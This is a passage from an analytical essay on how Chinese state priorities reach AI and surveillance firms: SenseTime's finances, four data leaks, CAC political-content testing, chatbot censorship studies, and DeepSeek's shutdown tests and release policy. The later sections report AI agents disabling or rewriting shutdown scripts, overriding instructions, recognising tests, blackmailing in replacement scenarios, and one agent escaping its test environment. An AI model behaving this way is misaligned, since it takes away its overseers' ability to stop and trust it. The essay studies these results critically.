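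So the regime gets fewer protests and the companies get more products to sell. This is an unusually clear case of a ruler's interest reaching the builders, but the interest is in political control, and these data don't measure whether the software is secure. A program with a back door counts as one new product, just as a secure one does, and the protest figures wouldn't change if a foreign intelligence service copied every face in a police database.

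The arrangement could even make security worse. Beraja and colleagues suggest that companies benefit from police contracts partly because they get access to large amounts of police data, which help them develop other products. Each company with access is another place the data can leak from. Cheng and Lim found that the state restricts how contractors use government data, but those restrictions don't secure a database that has been left open to anyone.

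### SenseTime and its unpaid bills

SenseTime is a contractor whose police and city government customers have been slow to pay. Its city software, SenseFoundry, ran in 21 cities at the end of 2018 and 119 by June 2021, mainly for municipal governments and their departments. It could monitor public facilities and natural disasters as well as people. This business brought in more than 47% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2021, according to The Standard's *Testing time for SenseTime IPO*. By the end of 2022, SenseTime served 162 cities.

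Many customers didn't pay on time. The amounts below are in billions of yuan and cover all of the company's customers.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bills | 7.80 | 7.91 | 5.90 | 7.04 |
| More than three years old | 0.63 | 1.54 | 3.34 | 3.26 |
| Set aside for possible non-payment | 2.58 | 4.19 | 3.38 | 3.28 |

At the end of 2023, customers owed SenseTime more than twice that year's revenue, and 84% of the debt was over a year old. The company explained that customers for city projects typically take a long time to pay because of their internal approval processes, and that some customers in or close to the public sector faced "temporary budget constraints".

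A buyer can give a supplier a good reason to fix a fault by withholding payment until it is fixed. But SenseTime said its customers paid late because of budgets and paperwork, so a careful contractor would have waited as long as a careless one. Late payment also discourages maintenance, because a company that has installed a system and is still waiting to be paid can save money by spending less time maintaining it. There is no evidence that SenseTime neglected its cities' systems for this reason, but it did decide to do less of this business, cutting the city segment from 30% of revenue to under 10% in 2023.

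SenseTime has since become mainly a generative AI company. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts generative AI at 79.9% of its revenue of 2.91 billion yuan. Computer vision, which it sells to commercial and foreign customers as well as Chinese cities, brought in 17.1%. The company reported a profit of 617 million yuan, its first since going public in 2021, but the profit depended on gains from investments and from giving up control of subsidiaries. Under its own adjusted measure, which leaves out changes in the value of investments, it lost 386 million yuan.

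SenseTime's finances have improved. It collected a record 4.87 billion yuan from customers in 2025, and its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports that its cash conversion cycle, roughly the time between spending money and getting it back from customers, fell from 228 days to 129. But most of the very old debts remain.

As companies move away from city contracts, the state has less influence over them as a customer. A company that gets most of its income elsewhere has less to lose by disappointing a police bureau, especially one that pays late. Beijing can still threaten the company with regulation or prosecution, but those threats only work if somebody notices that a system is badly maintained.

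However, SenseTime's newer customers may push it to improve human override. The company says the software behind its AI agents manages permissions, checks how tasks are done and keeps records that auditors can trace, though the filing includes no test results. It served more than 1,000 organisations in the first half of 2026, in fields including banking, insurance and government. A bank that lets an agent handle claims will want to be able to stop it, so this is the case in the multitask model where control helps output.

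### Four leaks

In February 2019, the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found a database that was open to the internet without a password. It belonged to SenseNets, a facial-recognition company in Shenzhen, and held the identity card numbers, addresses and photographs of more than 2.5 million people. It also held about 6.7 million locations recorded within 24 hours, many of them in Xinjiang, with labels such as "mosque" and "hotel".

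SenseNets was at fault for not setting a password, which is among the most basic precautions. Some people blamed SenseTime because the names are similar. SenseTime had co-founded SenseNets with NetPosa, a video surveillance firm that held most of the shares, but had reportedly sold its stake in 2018. It therefore shares responsibility for creating SenseNets, but there is no evidence that it ran the database. The authorities announced no punishment.

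The Shanghai leak was far larger. In mid-2022 an anonymous seller asked ten bitcoin, then about $200,000, for police records that the seller said covered a billion people. Nobody has confirmed the total, but journalists phoned people listed in a sample, and several confirmed details they had given only to the police. Security researchers traced the leak to a management page that had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year.

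The records were on Alibaba's cloud service, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the Shanghai authorities had called in Alibaba executives for talks. It is still unclear whether a police employee or a contractor left the page open. The government never publicly acknowledged the leak, censors removed discussion of it, and no punishment became public. Officials may have disciplined somebody in secret, which could make the people involved more careful, but contractors in other cities would learn little from it.

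The Shanghai case also shows a risk of joining databases. In 2020, ChinaFile found that China had no single database for all its surveillance data, and that even an advanced system might lose track of a person who crossed a county line. This frustrates police, but it limits how much data one thief can take. Shawan's planners wanted to feed video from hotels, schools, internet cafés and petrol stations into one police platform, and buyers in several other provinces asked for the same. Adding more data to such a platform makes it a more valuable target for thieves.

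Neither leak contained much about how contractors work, but one in February 2024 did. Somebody posted more than 500 internal files from i-SOON, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments and tracked dissidents for China's police and intelligence services. In the chat logs, employees complained about low pay. The Associated Press examined the files and reported that managers courted officials over long drinking sessions, colluded with competitors to rig bids, and paid "introduction fees" to people who brought in projects. A company that wins contracts by drinking with officials has less reason to compete on quality, and an official who has taken a fee has a reason not to inspect the work closely.

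The hacking company i-SOON failed to protect its own files. American prosecutors later said it charged the Chinese security services between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. This is an extreme case of paying for output that the buyer can count.

Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, though an unhappy employee is an obvious suspect. Chinese police investigated the leak, according to i-SOON employees who spoke to the Associated Press, but announced no penalties. In March 2025 the United States charged eight i-SOON employees and two Ministry of Public Security officers with hacking. None of the ten was in custody. If the charges penalised the company at all, it was for hacking that its customers had paid for rather than for its poor security.

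In September 2025, journalists and human rights groups published analyses of more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks. The company sells equipment for filtering and monitoring internet traffic and has links to Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall. The documents describe work in Xinjiang and sales to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The published analyses deal mainly with technology and exports, with little on pay or kickbacks. It is unclear whether a hacker broke in or an employee copied the documents, and the authorities have announced no punishment.

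The Geedge leak also included source code, the instructions engineers write to make a program. This could damage the regime more than a list of names would, because people who want to get around the censorship can study the code for weaknesses. Geedge's customers face the same risk, although they had no part in protecting the files.

Four leaks among tens of thousands of contracts are too few to show how common such failures are. But in all four cases the surveillance kept working, and the failure became known only because a researcher, a seller or a leaker made it public. A foreign intelligence service that found the same open database would have kept quiet, and the contractor would have kept collecting its maintenance fees.

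## Political content: how regulators make AI firms comply

Political obedience is the kind of control most likely to reach the companies intact, because a chatbot's forbidden answers are easy to see. Chinese regulators check for them before and after a product goes on sale.

### Getting a chatbot past the CAC

Since August 15, 2023, China's interim rules for generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values". A company whose service could influence public opinion or help people organise must also complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe this as an extension of China's existing social media censorship, in which companies remove forbidden material themselves and the CAC monitors them.

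The company first tests itself, using the method in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its drafters meant it to support the filing process, so applicants have good reason to follow it. DeepSeek, iFlytek, CNCERT and a police research institute helped draft it.

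Under the standard, the company samples each source of training data and drops any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content. It keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. The questions cover 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, age discrimination and the leaking of trade secrets, but none involves a model resisting shutdown.

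The company also needs two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Testers then draw random samples.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to general test questions, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
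| The same, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit in the last row means a model cannot pass the easiest way, by refusing everything that sounds political. It has to describe China's political system when a student asks, but refuse to explain how to overthrow it.

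Companies will probably aim above the pass marks, because a model that only just meets them could fail a test by chance. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average would pass a 300-question test only a little more than half the time. One that refuses 97% would pass about 98 times in 100.

The standard also has security rules, which require companies to look for back doors in their models and separate the training environment from the one that serves users. Assessors check for back doors by reviewing technical plans and records, but they check political content by questioning the model. A company with a careless security team could therefore pass the back-door check with good paperwork, but paperwork won't stop its chatbot from giving a forbidden answer when assessors question it.

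The political test also has a weakness, because the company writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which is close to what the teacher in Greenville did. Specialised CAC teams have audited Chinese models themselves, with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries, according to Carnegie Endowment research that Pan and Xu quote. These audits should make training to the test less useful, because a model that has learned only the company's questions may fail when an official asks different ones.

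By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions had gone through a simpler registration with local offices because they use a model that has already completed filing. In November 2025, the totals were 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The CAC announces only successful filings, so we can't tell how many applicants fail or give up.

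### After the launch

Companies must keep their filings up to date, and a major change can lead to a new security review, as Anastasopoulos and Lian note. Under the standard, companies should also repeat their own safety assessment after every important update. Most of this work probably stays inside the company. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a filing change for only one service, although Chinese companies update their models constantly.

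The interim rules contain no scale of fines. They refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and the CAC can fine a company or shut it down. It can also tell companies what to change. During a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and wrote strict rules for collecting web pages. The security company 360 improved the software it uses to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu take these examples from reports by the CAC, which had every reason to present the campaign as a success.

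The April 2026 sanctions over missing labels, a non-political violation, were milder than the maximum fine. According to Mills, local authorities only gave three ByteDance apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, warnings and orders to fix the problem. Companies may be catching most political failures before the CAC has to punish anyone, though the CAC could also be handling them privately.

### The essay on iFlytek's tablet

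In October 2023 a Chinese parent complained to iFlytek about an essay on a child's study tablet. The essay was about Lin Xiangru, a statesman of the third century BC, but it also called Mao "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. According to *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023), customer service replied that the essay had already been reviewed. Photographs of the complaint spread online.

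On October 24, iFlytek's shares fell by 10%, the exchange's daily limit, and the company lost about 12 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in market value. This loss was more than a thousand times the maximum fine under today's Cybersecurity Law. The chairman, Liu Qingfeng, held about 128 million shares, so the fall cost him roughly 660 million yuan on paper.

The essay probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Four days earlier, the shares had dropped 5.1% after the company reported an 82% fall in quarterly profit, according to Shi (2023), in *IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*. The company also launched a new language model on October 24, and the shares had fallen more than 8% after its previous launch in August. Still, Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model "Spark 3.0"* called the essay the most likely reason.

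Journalists reported no fine or order from a regulator. The penalty came from shareholders, who presumably expected that the state would punish iFlytek or that customers would leave. Schools and parents were important customers, since the education business had brought in more than 6 billion yuan in 2022. Investors can therefore punish a company for a political mistake within hours, but only if they believe that officials care about it.

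Liu soon said that a supplier had provided the essay for trial use and that iFlytek had punished both the supplier and its own staff, according to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*. Reuters couldn't verify the parent's account. If Liu was right, no AI model wrote the essay, although social media users had accused the device of generating it, and iFlytek suffered for a text that somebody else had written. The incentive to control political content seems to have reached the supplier and staff without weakening much.

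iFlytek took down the essay and began using its language model's content review to check material on the tablet more strictly. Radio Free Asia's *China passes 'patriotic education' law to reinforce party line* reported that the company would also suspend sales of the device, but accounts differ on this.

iFlytek missed an essay from a supplier even though it had previously censored political content more than its competitor Baidu. In 2018 iFlytek's translation app withheld results for "Tiananmen", "independence" and "Xi Jinping", while Baidu's rival app showed no similar restrictions, as Soo and Meng reported in *Chinese AI champion iFlytek censors politically sensitive terms*.

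### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and some in 2025. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of them, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

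Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Another response questioned whether the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng was an activist.

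These differences could have come from the training data. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it might lack information even if its developer censored nothing. State propaganda in the data also has an effect. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English.

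But censored data can't easily explain why the Chinese models also refused far more questions than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English. On 30 less sensitive topics, the gap was much smaller. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. We would expect this if the rules caused the refusals, but one early model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu also warn that their study can't prove causation.

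DeepSeek built its R1 model partly from an earlier one, V3, but much of R1's censorship probably came from its later training rather than from what the two models had in common. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because the researchers had chosen prompts that R1 wouldn't answer.

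DeepSeek also filters some requests outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompts that DeepSeek's online service answered only with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Someone who downloads the model avoids such a filter but still gets the refusals that come from training.

More recent models still treat China differently from other subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how often four of them explicitly refused English requests about China and about foreign subjects.

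| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign subjects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |

The requests differed from Pan and Xu's, so the higher figures don't show that DeepSeek has become stricter. The gap between the columns is more informative, because a model that was merely cautious about politics would refuse both kinds of request, roughly as Doubao does.

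*InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for claims that are critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims and 18% of those involving critical ones. The compliance rate of the larger V4 Pro fell by 55 percentage points. For ten of the 19 models tested, the rate fell by less than ten points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims than with the harmless ones.

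This happens outside China too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, and that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often when asked in Russian. Some of these refusals may not be censorship, since a model that says it has never heard of a politician can count as refusing.

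### Damage to other work

Training a model to avoid certain subjects may also make it worse at unrelated tasks. The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words in prompts affected the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025)). It paired 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*.

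About 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to neutral prompts was vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. The flaws included passwords written directly into the code and careless handling of user input. The model also refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, although its written reasoning contained a valid plan for the work (VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*).

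The refusals look like a direct result of political training, but the cause of the bad code is less clear. DeepSeek is unlikely to have sabotaged it, because the people most likely to ask for software for a power station in Tibet are Chinese engineers and officials. More plausibly, R1 learned to associate words like "Tibet" with things it should do badly or not at all. The mention of an industrial system may also account for part of the difference. Newer models may not have this fault.

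If the political training is to blame, it creates a security problem for the ruler. A local government in Tibet or Xinjiang could hardly describe its own work without using sensitive words, so it would get less secure software, and these are the regions where Beijing worries most about security. The company would have little reason to notice, because the CAC tests whether the model refuses the questions it is supposed to and doesn't check whether this training has made its code worse.

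### When Weibo disobeyed

Companies haven't always complied this well. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) studied leaked documents from Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and found that the company disobeyed 16% of the government's directives.

A former employee had collected the documents so that "people can study" them. Each contains the orders for a ten-hour day shift or a fourteen-hour night shift, according to *The business of censorship* (2016) by CPJ, a group that defends journalists. Some date from a dispute over press freedom at the newspaper Southern Weekly in January 2013. When CPJ asked Sina whether the documents were genuine, a representative said the company didn't verify unofficial documents.

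Weibo then had about 150 censors. They worked in Tianjin, a city half an hour by train from Beijing, with low rents and nearby universities that supplied cheap graduates (China Books Review's *Censors Life* (2026)). Some orders listed keywords to remove. Others were vague, because a specialist had brought them back from government meetings about the "spirit" of larger meetings. Orders came from many sources, and the former employee said that even the Ministry of Agriculture could order Weibo to delete posts (China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*).

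Miller annotated the documents and compared them with posts that Weibo had actually censored, which he retrieved from databases of hundreds of millions of posts. He concluded that the company disobeyed mainly because it was afraid of censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Orders from so many agencies made the problem worse. This is a delegation gap, since the government wanted posts deleted and Weibo wanted the users who came to read them.

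The 16% is a share of all directives, so ignoring an order about vegetable prices would count as much as ignoring one about a protest. Weibo obeyed the other 84%, and the documents are more than a decade old.

AI companies seem to have less room to disobey than Weibo did. Weibo's users came partly for news and gossip, including stories that officials wanted to suppress, whereas most people who use a chatbot for homework or programming lose little if it won't discuss Tiananmen, so an AI company loses fewer customers by refusing. It also needn't worry much about losing them to a less obedient Chinese rival, because its Chinese competitors must pass the same test before they launch. And a regulator can ask every model the same 300 questions but could never read every post on Weibo. A model that answered 16% of the forbidden questions would fall far short of the pass mark.

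Companies still have some freedom. Baichuan's model refused almost twice as many of Pan and Xu's questions as Ernie Bot did, yet both were on the market. The standard also forbids too many refusals, so a company that wants its model to answer more questions can cite that limit. Competition may matter more abroad, where customers can choose American models and the CAC doesn't test the answers. When a company publishes its model's weights, other people can also train the refusals away.

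Newer companies may also be less willing than Weibo to defy regulators. A social network could delete an illegal post and blame the user who wrote it, but when a chatbot insults Mao, the insult comes from the company's own product.

### Golden shares and Party organisations

The state can also influence companies from within, for example through golden shares, which are stakes of about 1% that can carry a veto. Freedom House's *Beijing's impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba "golden shares"* (2023) noted a new round of such purchases in leading technology firms, including Alibaba. The rights vary by company. According to Weibo's filings for American investors, a state-backed company bought 1% of Weibo's main Chinese operating company in 2020, and can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content.

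Party organisations are far more common. The Party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese law requires companies to support the organisation's activities. In state-owned firms, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters. In private firms like DeepSeek or SenseTime, a Party organisation is supposed to promote the Party's policies and see that the company obeys the law, but it has no general right to overrule managers. It may still have influence, since a manager who ignores its secretary could antagonise officials outside the company.

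There is little evidence that golden shares or Party organisations change how AI models answer questions, although a director with a veto could stop a product. The refusal rates show no consistent link. A state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese company in 2021, and ByteDance's Doubao refused more requests about China than the other three models. But an Alibaba subsidiary also has a golden share, and Alibaba's Qwen refused the fewest.

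The state may not need either tool for this purpose. Every public chatbot has to meet the same standard whoever owns the company, including those made by the many AI champions with no recorded state shareholder. Golden shares might matter more for questions that no standard covers, such as whether to launch a new kind of product. Weibo would be a good place to look for an effect, because the leaked logs are several years older than its golden share. Newer logs, if they leaked, could show whether Weibo still ignores one order in six with a state director on its board.

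## Stopping and overseeing AI: what tests of DeepSeek and its new policy show

The standard test for Chinese chatbots doesn't cover whether people can switch a model off, so a developer needs some other reason to work on this. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, is a good case to examine for such a reason. In October and November 2026, two Chinese organisations published tests of whether DeepSeek's models let people stop them. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will not release a model for public download.

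### Two tests of shutdown

Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of AI agents powered by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. In the week after its October 17 release, this was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, where it processed about 33.6 trillion tokens. In some tests the agent was warned that it would soon be shut down, and it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

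In a longer task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job" can still override caution. An agent can behave like this without wanting to survive. Shutdown is an obstacle to its task because it can't finish clearing a backlog after somebody turns it off. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese studies with similar results, in which agents put finishing the task before safety or disguised their actions as legitimate.

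DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to test a different model, the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Guardrails are filters that run around the model on the provider's servers.

| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
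|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| DeepSeek's role | No funding, free computing or special access | Paid a fee agreed in advance |
| Resisted shutdown | 39% after a bare warning | 40% without guardrails |
| Resisted with a safeguard | 2% when told to allow shutdown | 12% with guardrails |
| Compared with | Earlier V4 models | April version of V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 (Z.AI), Kimi K3 (Moonshot), GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |

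The two figures near 40% probably match by coincidence, because the models, tests and safeguards were all different. Fangcun added a sentence to the instructions, which any customer can do for free, while Concordia compared the model with and without the provider's filters.

Even a 2% failure rate may be too high for an office that uses agents every day. If that rate held in ordinary use and each attempt were independent, an office that shut down its agent 35 times would have about an even chance of at least one failure. If an agent disables the shutdown script, the office can still cut the power, and DeepSeek can cut off anyone who uses the model through its servers. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. For now, the main danger is that nobody will notice a failed shutdown until the agent has done some damage.

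### How far to trust the results

Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek agreed not to review, change or block the findings. These terms seem to have worked, since the 40% figure reflects poorly on DeepSeek. But DeepSeek chose which model to submit and can choose whether to pay for another test. Fangcun had no such client for its tests, and ran them through the public interface that any customer can use.

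Both groups found progress. Fangcun's model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail, access to dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow shutdown. Concordia found V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version. With guardrails on, it was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. It was still clearly more likely than the other models to persuade people on harmful topics.

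The largest doubt about both tests is that the models often appeared to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in the shutdown test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may treat the situation as a game and disable a script that it would otherwise leave alone. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it happens to real users.

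Guardrails also matter less than the 12% figure suggests, because they don't come with a downloaded model. Any office that runs a DeepSeek model on its own network has to supply its own filters, and if it doesn't, the 40% result is more relevant.

The missing filters also affect security. When Concordia's testers attacked the model and adapted their methods, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

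### American models fail too

Xi wants AI "always under human control", yet a leading Chinese company sells a model that sometimes disables its off switch. American companies, which have no autocrat above them, have had the same trouble, so these results don't necessarily show a delegation gap.

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow shutdown. The same year, Anthropic tested several companies' models in a fictional office where each model learned of a plan to replace it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 in 80%, and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. These models are now old, but the problem persists. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got out of its test environment and broke into the systems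 of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

Ratings of whole companies don't closely follow political system either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to xAI in the United States and to Mistral in France, and gave Anthropic the highest grade.

Nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent reliably accept shutdown, so a company that tried as hard as Xi wanted might still fail. A poor test result alone doesn't show that DeepSeek cares less about override than Beijing does. The difference between DeepSeek's strict political refusals and its weaker shutdown results isn't conclusive either, because training a model to refuse questions about Tiananmen is easier than training an agent to stop halfway through a long task.

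Comparing what companies give up is more useful. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal training in 2026 to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. DeepSeek has announced no comparable delay. It may place less value on being able to override its models, or its models may be less capable and give it less reason to stop. Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the leading models in every area it tested.

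### When DeepSeek will withhold a model

DeepSeek's new policy could eventually require that kind of sacrifice. The 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary", posted in the Transparency Center on the company's website, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, so the policy covers human override.

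Before a release, staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters for override because a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to is a different problem from one that deceives them whenever this helps with a task.

The company decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to let people download it. For downloads, it compares the model with rival models in each of the four areas, instead of using one overall score.

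| Level | Compared with other models | Can people download it? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Yes, after the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Only after a risk analysis, stricter safeguards, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Only if the risk analysis also shows a recorded safety margin and the committee approves |

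According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), staff must also consider releasing the weights of L2 models in stages, and should prefer safeguards that still work after someone downloads the model. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a model at any level, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability (凤凰网, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

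Testing without guardrails is the most useful part of the policy for human override, because it shows how the model will behave on somebody else's computer. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes this testing as a requirement before any release of weights. If DeepSeek had looked only at the version with filters, it would have seen the 12% rather than the 40%.

### The trouble with comparing models to their rivals

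Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for misuse, because a DeepSeek model adds little danger if criminals can already download one that is better at hacking. Staff are supposed to record this marginal contribution, along with how severe, likely and uncertain the harm is and how much the release adds to the total risk from all models.

The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control. An agent that ignores a stop command in a county office does the same damage whether or not a worse agent exists elsewhere. The comparison could also loosen DeepSeek's rules without DeepSeek deciding to loosen them. When a competitor releases a more dangerous open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that would have been rated L2 can drop to L1.

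Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested, which correspond to DeepSeek's four. If DeepSeek sorted models by ability, V4 Pro would be L1, and the company could publish its weights without asking the ethics committee, even though the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of cases. DeepSeek might avoid this by giving more weight to what a model tends to do, and the problem might also come up in the usual safety assessment. But the committee's approval is the policy's main extra check, and whether a model needs it depends first on how the model ranks.

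### Who decides and who checks

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so some of the people who approve a release do work that depends on releasing models. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), but these experts have no permanent seats.

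DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends, but it hasn't disclosed whether the evaluators' pay and promotion depend on the release.

With each release, DeepSeek promises a model card that confirms the assessment, lists the risks it covered, summarises the results (including any outside tests) and gives the reasons for publishing. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so a regulator or customer would have trouble telling a generous margin from a thin one. 程 points out that it isn't clear how anyone will quantify such a margin.

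The policy also commits DeepSeek to protecting its models and infrastructure from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. For an open-weight model, this protection matters mainly before publication. Afterwards, anyone can download the weights, and the company can only follow public reports of problems and collect complaints.

### What rivals are doing

In November 2026, before DeepSeek's results came out, Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test its unreleased Hy4 model, according to Stan. This timing is better than DeepSeek's, because Concordia published its results three months after the date in V4 Pro 0813's name. Fangcun therefore has paying or potential clients among DeepSeek's competitors, although there is no sign that this affected its DeepSeek tests.

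Other companies' published measures have mostly dealt with harmful content. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of free models that screen prompts and answers. Moonshot's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included tests with harmful requests. These measures help against misuse, but filtering harmful content does little to make an agent accept shutdown.

Promises alone are a poor guide to what a company will do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. A year later DeepSeek released V3.2, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company's approach to safety testing. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't dangerous, but argued that developers need to find out whether a model is dangerous before they release it.

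### What Beijing has asked for

If state pressure explains DeepSeek's change, the state's demands should include something about human override. But most of them concern who gets the technology.

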